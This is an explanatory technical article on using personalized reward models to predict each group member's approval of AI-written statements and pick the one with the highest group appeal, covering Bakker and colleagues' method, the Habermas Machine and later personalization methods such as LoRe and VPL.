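# Using reward models to predict individual approval and rank outputs for a group

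## Reward models, individual ratings and the procedure in outline

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates, as a number, how much people would approve of a text. Developers train reward models on human judgements and use them mainly to improve chatbots. Since 2022 researchers have also used them to estimate how much each member of a particular group would approve of a text. A fixed rule combines these estimates into one score for each text, and the group receives the text with the highest score. This can give people who disagree about a policy a statement that most of them, or with luck all of them, would be willing to sign. Nobody in the group votes before the text is chosen, so the choice depends on predicted approval. The main questions about the method are therefore how accurate the predictions are and how the result is affected where they are wrong.

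### Candidates, ratings and comparisons

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text before it. Developers fit the model to a very large body of writing, and it produces new text by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the end. The result continues the text but need not be a useful answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with two large models prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The first, trained only to predict the next token, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention other office-holders, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The second, which had further training, partly on human feedback, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

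Software usually draws each token at random from the likely ones, so running the same request sixteen times will tend to give sixteen different texts. These texts are called candidates, and a person or a program will choose one of them.

People can judge candidates on a rating scale. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) set out the group method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, using a seven-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A person's answer on this scale is an agreement rating. Participants rated the quality of the writing separately, since a reader can find a statement clear and well argued and still reject it.

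A pairwise comparison holds less information, because it records only that one person preferred one candidate to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Comparisons are popular because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

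Ratings convert easily into comparisons, because anyone who gives one candidate a 6 and another a 3 has preferred the first. The conversion discards the size of the gap and where on the scale the two ratings lay. A person who rates two statements 2 and 1 produces the same comparison as a person who rates them 7 and 6, although only the second person would sign either statement. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce ratings to comparisons even when they have collected finer judgements.

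### What developers ordinarily do with a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the part that outputs the next token and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model on many pairwise comparisons until the preferred text in each pair tends to get the higher number. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

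P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of texts A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

The best-known use of such a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Lambert credits this technique with much of ChatGPT's early success and says it is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reward models as filters. They generate ten to thirty or more answers to each request and train the language model further on the top-scoring ones.

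Reranking, or best-of-N, requires no further training of the language model. The system generates N candidates for each request, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert reports that the more expensive tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation to get a better answer. The group method also uses reranking, but its score must represent the approval of several named people.

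### What a pooled reward model loses

Developers usually train a pooled reward model on everyone's judgements together, with no record of who gave which. If three of five people prefer text A to text B and the other two prefer B, the training data contain three entries of "A over B" and two of "B over A". The best fit sets the probability of preferring A at three fifths, which the formula converts to a score for A about 0.41 points higher than B's.

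That lead is the only information the model keeps about the five people. It would be the same whether each person picked A six times in ten or three always picked A and two always picked B. The model will also rank A above B for every group, even one made up of only the two people who prefer B.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that pooling treats judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct answer. This is reasonable for some tasks, such as Bakker and colleagues' example of summarising an article, where the facts in the article settle most disputes. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the assumption fits badly. Asked for the year of Malaysia's independence, some people will answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others will answer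 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Neither answer is a mistake, but a training process that aims at a single best answer keeps one and drops the other.

Pooling also combines people's preferences, by a rule that nobody picked. Halpern and colleagues show that a pooled model with unlimited data and complete flexibility ranks texts by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons a text wins against the alternatives. With a third text, C, added to the example, three people might rank the texts A, B, C and the other two B, C, A. Text A then beats each rival by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to nil. If every pair comes up equally often, A scores 60% and B scores 70%, the average of its 40% against A and 100% against C, so the model ranks B first.

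According to the same survey, many prominent projects replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before training. This puts A first, because A wins both of its contests, even though the five people's opinions have not changed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the training data, such as the judge's identity, and derives the Borda result specifically for chatbot training.

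A personalized reward model takes the text and some information about one person, and predicts that person's approval. Bakker and colleagues used a short paragraph in which the person stated their opinion on the question. The model is still trained on pairwise comparisons, but each comparison is linked to the opinion of the person who made it. For the five people above, it outputs five scores for A and five for B. A separate step then combines the scores using an explicit rule that people can change.

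### The procedure on a question about speed limits

Bakker and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Three participants first wrote down their opinions. One thought the higher limits were fine, but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another said yes, because slower driving would cut pollution, fuel use, tyre dust and deaths, and would hardly lengthen journeys. The third thought the limits were mostly right and approved of the reduced limits around local schools and parks.

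Next, a language model receives the question and all three opinions and generates sixteen candidate statements for the group. The researchers used a version of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and shuffled the order of the opinions for each candidate to get more variety.

The personalized reward model then predicts how much each participant would approve of each candidate. Its input is the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, with nothing about the other two participants. Its output is a single number. With three participants and sixteen candidates, it makes 48 predictions.

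A rule reduces these 48 numbers to sixteen, one for each candidate. The rule may be a social welfare function, which turns the members' scores into one score for the group, or a voting rule, which works from the members' rankings. Either way, the result is called the candidate's group appeal. In the speed-limit example, the researchers took the plain average. The table shows this step for three made-up candidates with made-up scores.

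| Candidate | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower every limit | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Keep the limits, enforce them better near schools | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Leave everything as it is | 0.5 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The participants then receive the candidate with the greatest group appeal, which in the table is the one about enforcement. The real system returned a similar statement, which opened with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate". It then called for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for teaching people more about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

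Most parts of the statement are easy to trace to a participant. Enforcement came from the first, fuel and pollution from the second, and schools and the general satisfaction from the third. On the question itself, though, the statement sides against the second participant, who wanted lower limits, and offers a sentence about education instead. It also omits the first participant's wish for lower limits in built-up areas. The reward model has to use one paragraph from each of these two participants to estimate whether they would accept the compromise.

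As the last step in the experiments, participants rated their agreement with the returned statement and with statements from other versions of the system. These ratings test the method, and in the training rounds they also provided the data for the reward model. They don't affect which statement is returned, because the system has already chosen it based only on predicted approval.

### Where the idea came from and what people use it for

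Opinion polls count fixed answers to fixed questions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe a progression from polling to online platforms such as Polis, where participants write statements and vote on one another's, and to Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on the social network X. Software on these platforms looks for statements supported by people who otherwise have little in common, but it can choose only from what participants have written. A language model can write new statements, and a reward model can estimate votes that nobody has cast. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined the two as an alternative to the usual practice of fitting a model to one "generic" user. Revel and Pénigaud write that the idea emerged independently in a Harvard lab. The lab's paper, *Generative Social Choice*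 (2023), also uses a language model to write statements for a group, scores them by predicted agreement and keeps the highest-scoring one, but it came out a year after the DeepMind paper and cites it.

So far people have used the method mostly to find statements that a group can endorse. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants and then in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. Group members can criticise the first statement, and the system then generates and ranks revised ones. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system turns predicted approvals into rankings and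 holds a simulated election, which avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines which voting rule such an election should use, with attention to minorities. Using X's fact-checking data, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, generated a hundred candidate notes for a disputed post, predicted how each member of a randomly drawn jury of past raters would judge them, and returned the note with the best combined score. Bakker and colleagues also suggested merging online reviews, writing documents with several authors and helping organised groups reach decisions. Revel and Pénigaud would not use the statements to make binding decisions, and see them instead as a way for a group to learn about itself.

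## Training a reward model on each person's own ratings

A personalized reward model needs examples from people who have each stated an opinion and judged some texts. Bakker and colleagues collected these examples in online sessions of 45 minutes to an hour. They recruited UK residents through a crowd-sourcing platform, paid them about £15 an hour on average, and brought in new people for every session to get a wider range of opinions.

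The researchers used a language model, Chinchilla, to write the questions. They repeatedly showed it ten questions from a handwritten list of 152, such as "Should short haul flights be banned within the UK?", until it had produced 3,500 new ones. They then checked each by hand and kept 2,922. The discarded questions included some that were nonsensical, some that were too narrow or too broad for people to disagree about sensibly, and some that were likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, for example about race, religion or sex. This protected the participants but gave the reward model little chance to learn how people judge statements on such subjects.

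### Opinions, candidates and two ratings each

Participants worked in groups of four or five on four questions in turn. They had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The software blocked pasting, and participants were asked not to look anything up. If someone ran out of time, the language model wrote the group's statements without that person's opinion.

After a wait of up to two minutes, participants saw the candidates one at a time. The screen showed the question and the participant's own opinion above each candidate, with menus for rating agreement and quality. After going through all the candidates, participants went through them again in a new random order. The software removed anyone who ran out of time more than once, though they still received full pay.

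In the training sessions, each person rated six candidate statements per question. The language model based two of the six on five opinions, two on four and two on three, and participants did not know that any opinions had been left out. Bakker and colleagues did this so that the training data would cover groups of three, four and five. As a result, people also rated statements written without their opinions. That probably helped the reward model, because even a statement based on everyone's opinions can neglect one of them. The speed-limit statement, for instance, left out the first participant's wish for lower limits in built-up areas. A model trained only on ratings from people whose opinions were used would have seen fewer such cases.

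### Which raters the consistency check removes

Because participants rated everything twice, the researchers could measure how far people agreed with themselves. They used Cohen's kappa with linear weights, which compares the change in a person's ratings with the change that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two ratings of the same candidate) / (average gap between any first-pass rating and any second-pass rating)

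Kappa is 1 for someone who repeats every rating exactly, and about 0 for someone whose second ratings are unrelated to the first. Suppose a participant rates six candidates 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, then rates them 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 on the second pass. Two ratings have moved by one point, so the average gap is 2/6, or 0.33. Comparing every first-pass rating with every second-pass rating gives an average gap of 1.83, so kappa is 1 − 0.33/1.83, or 0.82.

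In the early batches of data, Bakker and colleagues found that participants fell into two clusters, divided at about 0.6, which psychometricians also commonly use as the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. The researchers took large differences between a person's two ratings as a sign of inattention, so they dropped everyone below 0.6. They considered this threshold fairly lenient, but it removed about a third of the training participants, leaving 1,028 of 1,524.

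Much of the data the check removed was presumably random clicking, which could only mislead the model. But kappa also depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Suppose another participant finds all six candidates acceptable and rates them 6, 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5 the first time and 6, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 5 the second. Two ratings have again moved by one point, but the ratings are so close together that chance alone would produce an average gap of only 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.33, and the check removes this participant, who was as consistent as the first but liked all the candidates.

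The researchers calculated one kappa per participant rather than per question, which gives most people a wider spread of ratings and reduces this effect without removing it. The check also excludes people who changed their minds on a second reading, since reconsidering and clicking at random both lower kappa. Bakker and colleagues applied the same threshold to the people who tested the finished system and kept 1,164 of 1,687, so those results also describe the more consistent two-thirds.

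### From ratings to pairs

Six candidates make fifteen pairs. For ratings of 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, one pair is a tie (5 and 5) and four differ by one point (7 and 6, 6 and 5 twice, 3 and 2). The researchers discarded these five, leaving ten pairs in which the preferred candidate leads by at least two points.

This rule comes from the paper's appendix. The main text mentions only the removal of ties, which would leave fourteen pairs in the example. According to the appendix, Bakker and colleagues tried both rules and found that the stricter one led to faster training and better predictions, even on test pairs that included one-point gaps.

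It may seem strange that a model learns more from less data. The reason is probably that a one-point gap is weak evidence of a preference. The participant with the kappa of 0.82 first rated the top two candidates 7 and 6, which makes a preference, and then rated both of them 6, which makes a tie. A wobble of one point cannot wipe out a lead of two. (Bakker and colleagues do not explain how they merged a candidate's two ratings into one, so the example of the fifteen pairs simply assumes a single rating for each.)

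The rule gives people with mild reactions less influence on the model. Someone who rates the candidates 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 contributes two pairs, and someone who rates them 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 contributes none. Someone who uses the whole scale, with ratings of 7, 7, 4, 4, 1 and 1, contributes twelve. Since every pair has the same weight in training, this third person can affect the model six times as much as the first.

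Mild reactions seem to have been common. If all 1,028 participants had rated six candidates on each of four questions, their ratings would have made about 62,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for validation, which would leave about 49,000 pairs for training. The final training set had 10,434, or roughly three of every fifteen. Some participants must have missed ratings, so the starting figure was lower, but the person in the example, with ten surviving pairs, was probably still much more opinionated than average.

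Bakker and colleagues' comparison of the two rules is somewhat reassuring here, because the stricter rule did better on a test set that included one-point pairs, and people with mild reactions supply plenty of those. But the result was an average over all pairs, which can rise while the predictions for some people get worse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbot answers, counts every pair with different ratings, which leaves only two of its 1,309 participants without a usable pair. Its main measure is the share of pairs that a model orders correctly for each participant, averaged over participants, so a person with three pairs counts as much as a person with thirty.

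### What the model reads

The reward model is a copy of Chinchilla with an added layer that computes a score from the internal state after the last token. It scores the two candidates in a pair separately. For each one, it reads a short document containing the question, the participant's opinion and that candidate.

The opinion is the only part of the input that distinguishes one participant from another (the next section compares other ways of describing a person). One round from the evaluation sessions, on whether to ban smoking in the home, shows why the input must include it. Participant 3 wanted a ban and the other three opposed one. The table gives their agreement ratings for four statements, with the verbal labels converted to numbers.

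| Statement, in brief | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ban it in homes where there are children | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban it in the home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Smoking is a bad habit, but a ban in the home is the wrong remedy | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Participants 1, 2 and 4 rated the public-places statement three or four points above the outright ban, while Participant 3 rated the ban three points higher. If the model's input were only the two statements, its training examples would contradict each other. If the input also includes each participant's written opinion, the model can learn to associate a preference for the ban with a paragraph about pressure on the health service, and the opposite preference with paragraphs about privacy or the difficulty of enforcement.

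The statement in the bottom row opposes a ban in the home, yet the three people who opposed such a ban disagreed with it, and the one supporter agreed. Perhaps the opponents disliked the wording or read carelessly. If these ratings had been training data, the two-point rule would have kept the comparison between this statement and the public-places statement for all four participants, although both statements take the same side. The consistency check would also have missed the problem if people gave similar ratings the second time. Neither filter compares a person's ratings with the opinion that person wrote, and the model has to learn how the two are related.

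### The loss

Training consists of making many small adjustments that reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula first turns the two scores into a probability that the participant prefers one candidate to the other. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual preference:

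loss = −ln P(preferred candidate) = ln(1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_other))

Suppose the model scores candidate A at 1.2 and candidate B at 0.4 for one participant. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that this person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. If the person did prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person preferred B (probability 0.31), the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

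Each adjustment raises the preferred candidate's score and lowers the other's. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual preference, so it is 0.31 when the model was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. If the model had put A ahead by three points, the loss would have been 0.05 for a correct prediction, with hardly any push, and 3.05 for a wrong one. Most of the learning therefore comes from confident mistakes. Careless raters also do the most harm when the model is confident, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake if the preference was recorded wrongly.

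Once a pair passes the filter, the size of the rating gap has no effect. Both scores in a pair belong to the same participant, so the loss would not change if the model added five points to every score for one person and none for another. This becomes a problem when a rule combines several people's scores.

Later work has kept this loss. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes filtering AI outputs through a simulated jury, sums the loss over records that each contain two outputs and the identity of the annotator who compared them. Its model has to learn weights for each annotator during training, whereas Bakker and colleagues' model needs only a paragraph from a person, so it can score candidates for people who were not in its training data.

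### Two rounds of data

The researchers collected data in two rounds. They had no reward model in the first round, so the language model simply generated two candidates for each number of opinions. It was still the pretrained Chinchilla, given a prompt about a citizens' jury that had reached a consensus, at first with no examples and later with three. This round produced 6,639 pairs for the reward model.

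The researchers also used the ratings to improve the language model that writes the candidates. They trained it further on statements with good quality ratings, above 5 on average according to the appendix (the main text gives a cut-off of 6), and ignored the agreement ratings for this step. They wanted the model to write well and still take a variety of positions, so that the reward model would have real alternatives to choose from.

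In the second round, the improved generator wrote sixteen candidates for each number of opinions. The reward model from the first round chose two of the sixteen to show to participants, each under a different rule for combining the members' scores, since some rules favour the average member and others the least satisfied one. This added 3,795 pairs. Bakker and colleagues then trained a new reward model on all 10,434 pairs, starting again from the pretrained Chinchilla.

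The second round trained the reward model on the kind of statement it would later have to score. But participants saw only the candidates that the earlier reward model had ranked highest. If that model had wrongly given a low score to a statement people would have liked, nobody rated the statement, so the new ratings could not correct the error. Including a few randomly chosen candidates in each set would have exposed such errors, though participants would also have seen some weaker statements.

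The main danger in training a 70-billion-parameter model on only ten thousand pairs is overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The researchers therefore adjusted only the last 25 layers. For the first tenth of a pass through the data, they adjusted only the new layer that outputs the score. They stopped training when the loss on the questions they had set aside no longer fell.

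The loss on the held-out questions stopped falling very early. The first model trained for 440 steps of eight pairs, about half a pass through its data, and the second for 1,113 steps, about 0.8 of a pass, so the final model was never trained on some of its pairs. Bakker and colleagues attribute the early stop to heavy overlap among the pairs. One candidate can appear in five pairs from the same participant, and in more from the other members of the group, so the model had trained on nearly every candidate several times before the first pass was over. The 10,434 pairs therefore contain much less information than 10,434 unrelated comparisons would. This overlap is a good reason to set aside whole questions rather than individual pairs, because otherwise the same candidates would have appeared in both the training data and the held-out data.

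Bakker and colleagues stopped after two rounds because data and training were expensive and the second round had improved the models only slightly.

### What the Habermas Machine changed

The reward model in the Habermas Machine has the same basic design. Revel and Pénigaud say the system trains a separate reward model for each participant, on statements that participant has already ranked. Tessler and colleagues, who built it, describe a single model that works from each member's written opinion. With a single model, a newcomer only has to write a paragraph.

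The new reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the earlier number. An experiment in the 2022 paper had already suggested that a small model might be good enough. Bakker and colleagues trained a generator and a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters on the data they had collected with the large ones, and 224 people rated the results. Groups preferred the full-sized system's statements to the small system's 59% of the time, but the small system beat the large language model working from prompts alone about three times in four. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a smaller reward model, because the generator shrank too, and the small system benefited from data that the large one had generated. The attraction of a smaller reward model is speed, since participants wait while the system works. With five members and, say, 32 candidates, the reward model has to produce 160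 scores for a single statement.

The more important change is that the reward model learned from rankings. In Tessler and colleagues' sessions, people rated statements for agreement and quality, as before, but also ranked them by how much they agreed with them. In training, each person ranked four statements, and a ranking of four without ties gives six pairwise comparisons.

Ranking largely solves the problem of mild reactions. A person who would rate four statements 6, 6, 5 and 5 contributes no pairs under the two-point rule, but can contribute six by ranking them. Rankings also suit the system's simulated election, which uses rankings, not scores. However, a ranking doesn't show how close each decision was. Someone who can hardly tell two statements apart must still put one first, and the resulting pair looks the same as one from a person who strongly objects to the lower statement. The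 2022 rule removed most of these near-arbitrary pairs but also excluded many people, whereas ranking keeps both. Tessler and colleagues' larger pool of training participants, 2,110 compared with 1,524, should help average out some of that noise.

Changing the form of the data does not make up for people missing from the sample. The 2,110 participants were again UK residents from a crowd-sourcing platform. According to Tessler and colleagues, the participants' ages and other characteristics matched the population reasonably well, except that too few were over 65. The model therefore had relatively little data on how older people judge a compromise, although one of the nine questions the researchers later put to their virtual citizens' assembly was about the retirement age.

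## How the model represents the person whose approval it predicts

Bakker and colleagues' reward model takes as input a paragraph in which the participant gives an opinion on the question. Other researchers represent a person by numbers fitted to past choices, or by the transcript of a conversation. The choice of representation determines how much work each person has to do and how the system handles people who contributed nothing to the training data. A group that wants a joint statement will usually consist entirely of such people.

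A written opinion takes little effort to write and records where a person stands on the question at hand. Someone who wants to ban smoking in the home but opposes lower speed limits can express both views in two paragraphs. But people write down only what occurs to them. Someone who dislikes preachy wording, or who will accept almost any compromise if it is short, is unlikely to mention this in a paragraph about speed limits, though their past choices can reveal it.

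### PRISM and ratings that carry a name

Learning from past choices requires data that show who made each choice, and most public collections of feedback on chatbots lacked this information. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to fill this gap with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, and wrote a short description of their values.

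The participants then held conversations with chatbots, ideally six each: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers, each with a pseudonymous ID linked to the rater's profile. According to *PEARL* (2026), a study of preferences that change over time, it is the only public dataset with lasting IDs, profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers per request.

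With these IDs, researchers can train a method on half the people and test how well it predicts the choices of the other half. In the survey, participants also rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and after each conversation they rated how much the same qualities had affected their choice. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations or the design of the task may be responsible. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one general statement of a person's values could replace their opinion on each question.

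PRISM is an imperfect guide to how people would judge group statements. Participants chose their own topics, so two people rarely rated the same text, and a difference between their ratings may come from the topic rather than their tastes. They rated chatbot answers of about 50 words, not statements they might have to sign. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

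### A vector for each rater

The most direct way to use such data would be to train a separate reward model for each person, but nobody makes enough choices for that. *EXACT* (2026), which proposes a different way to personalize chatbots, reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons per person in PRISM. It also tests separate reward models for ten participants, starting from three different language models. Their pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicts which candidate the person preferred, was 50%, 55% or 59%, depending on the starting model. Guessing would score 50%.

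Researchers therefore let people share most of the model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a design in which a shared part turns any text into a vector, or list of numbers, and each rater has a vector of their own. To score a text for a rater, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The shared part is trained on everyone's choices, so each rater's own choices are needed only to estimate a short list of numbers. The paper also considers sorting raters into clusters with one reward model per cluster. This requires even fewer choices from each person, but everyone in a cluster gets the same predictions.

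A rater's vector can capture preferences the rater has never put into words, such as a dislike of long answers. But the rater can't read and correct it, as they could a paragraph describing them. The vector also exists only for people in the training data, so for a new rater, Park and colleagues freeze the part of the model shared by all raters and fit a new vector to that person's comparisons.

*CoPL* (2025) skips the fitting. The newcomer compares a few pairs of answers, and the system finds existing users whose predicted preferences match the newcomer's choices. It then averages those users' vectors, giving more weight to the closer matches. This works only if the training data include people like the newcomer, so someone with rare views will get a vector that describes people with different views.

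### Mixing a few shared reward functions

Low-rank reward modeling, or LoRe, reduces the personal part to a handful of weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train K reward functions that everyone shares. The score of person i for a text is a weighted sum of them:

r_i(text) = w_i1 × R_1(text) + w_i2 × R_2(text) + … + w_iK × R_K(text)

Each person's weights are zero or more and add up to one. Nobody decides in advance what each function represents. Training learns the functions and the weights together by minimising the usual loss on everyone's comparisons.

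Suppose one function gives answer A 3 points and answer B 1 point, and a second gives A 0 and B 1. For someone who weights the functions 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. The Bradley–Terry formula converts A's lead of 1.4 points into an 80% chance that this person prefers A. For someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.6 and B still scores 1.0, so the chance drops to 40%.

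When a newcomer arrives, Bose and colleagues keep the shared functions fixed and fit only the weights. This takes very little data, but when data are scarce, one more comparison can change the weights a lot. If w is the weight on the first function, A leads B by 3w − 1 points. For a newcomer who has made one comparison and preferred A, the loss keeps falling as w rises, so the best fit is the maximum, w = 1. The newcomer then compares C with D and prefers D. The first function puts C one point ahead, and the second puts D two points ahead. The best fit for both choices is w = 0.5, half the previous weight.

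*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses LoRe to add new members to its simulated jury, but allows negative weights, so a quality that some people like can count against a text for others. It cites a finding from work on PReF, a related method, that ten comparisons are enough to fit a newcomer's weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with PReF in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. In their test on simulated people with very diverse preferences, PReF's pairwise accuracy was 94% for people in the training data and 81% for newcomers.

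LoRe's weights stay the same from one question to the next, so they capture a lasting taste, such as a preference for cautious wording, better than a position on a particular policy. To predict that someone supports the smoking ban and opposes lower speed limits, the model would need a shared function that favours that combination.

### Inferring a vector from a handful of choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the fitting step with a second network, the encoder, that infers a person's vector from their past choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A new person compares a few pairs, perhaps two to eight. The encoder takes the pairs and the choices and outputs a range of plausible vectors, with a centre and a spread. The system draws one vector from this range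 and feeds it to the reward model along with the text to be scored.

During training, the encoder receives some of a person's choices, and the reward model predicts another choice by the same person. Poddar and colleagues adjust both networks together to improve that prediction. They also penalize ranges that are far from a standard one, which encourages the encoder to pass on only information that improves the prediction. Because the encoder learns to interpret choices in general, it can interpret a new person's choices without further training.

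The spread also helps to decide what to ask. Two people who differ in taste may both prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so that comparison reveals little about either person. Poddar and colleagues choose the comparisons that should narrow the spread most. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

They also had to adjust for differences in scale, because one person's scores can be far more spread out than another's. They replaced each text's score with the average probability that the person would prefer it to the other texts in the data. This puts every score between 0 and 1, but it still does not show how strongly anyone feels.

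VPL's strong results with chatbot answers came from simulated users. In one test, two users agreed on their favourite and least favourite of four kinds of pet but disagreed on the middle two. On the pairs where they disagreed, VPL was right every time and a pooled model 63% of the time. In another test, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. VPL reached 76% and the pooled model 47%. In both tests, the encoder only had to distinguish between two types of user. When Poddar and colleagues raised the number of types to four, in a test with a smaller language model, VPL fell to 61% and the pooled model scored 53%.

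Real people do not fall into just two types, and VPL seems to struggle to learn from the few choices each person makes. Bose and colleagues noticed that its vectors hardly changed when they gave it more examples from a new user. Lee and colleagues point to a known failure in which the encoder learns to produce nearly the same output for everyone.

Variational reward factorization combines VPL's encoder with LoRe's shared functions. As in VPL, the encoder infers a centre and a spread for each person, and the spread shrinks as it sees more of that person's choices. Each shared function also has a centre and a spread, and a person's weights depend on which functions lie closest to that person. A newcomer's weights therefore depend on patterns found across the whole population. The system computes them in under a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that fit the weights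 instead.

Lee and colleagues also move the prediction closer to 50% when the functions disagree. They divide the lead by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the functions' leads. In the LoRe example, the first function puts A two points ahead and the second puts it one point behind. For the person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, s² is 1.44, and the predicted chance that they prefer A drops from 80% to 75%. On PRISM, the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model.

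*One Adapts to Any*, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), takes a different approach to the problem of extreme weights. During training, the system treats each person as a newcomer. It adjusts that person's weights using a tenth of their data and checks the result on the rest. It then changes the common starting point and the shared functions so that the next adjustment works better. A real newcomer's weights begin at this starting point and move only one small step from it, so a single comparison cannot push them to an extreme.

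### How these methods do with real newcomers

Three of these papers test the methods on people from PRISM who were not in the training data, and the table gives the pairwise accuracy for these people. PAL, a method related to LoRe, represents each person as a mixture of a few typical people.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
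| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| The paper's own new method | (LoRe) | 64.9% | 61.6% |

VPL never beat the pooled model. LoRe's ten-point lead appears only in the paper that introduced it. Cai and colleagues followed much the same procedure, with the same minimum of six conversations per person, the same equal split between training people and newcomers, and features from the same underlying reward model. In their test, LoRe scored one point below the pooled model. The reason for the difference is unclear, but two later tests failed to reproduce the 71%, so it is a poor basis for planning.

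The two newer methods lead the pooled model by 0.7 and 1.4 points, but results commonly vary by half a point to a point between random splits of the data. Cai and colleagues reach 65.2% with a newer underlying model, which accounts for some of the gain they report. Their single adjustment step is so small on PRISM that a newcomer's weights probably stay close to the common starting point. If so, part of the remaining gain comes from better shared functions rather than knowledge of the person.

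Results are again more favorable with simulated people. With a very diverse simulated population, Bose and colleagues measured 93% for LoRe on newcomers and 86% for the pooled model. They created each simulated person by drawing random weights over ten existing reward models, which is the same structure LoRe assumes. The test shows that LoRe can recover such weights when they exist, but not that real preferences have this structure.

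More data per person might help, but the evidence is mixed. In tests using judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, each newcomer supplied 50 comparisons. When each training person supplied 100, LoRe beat the pooled model by six points in Bose and colleagues' test and by less than one in Cai and colleagues'. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) tests 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per newcomer, though few people would make 300 before a meeting.

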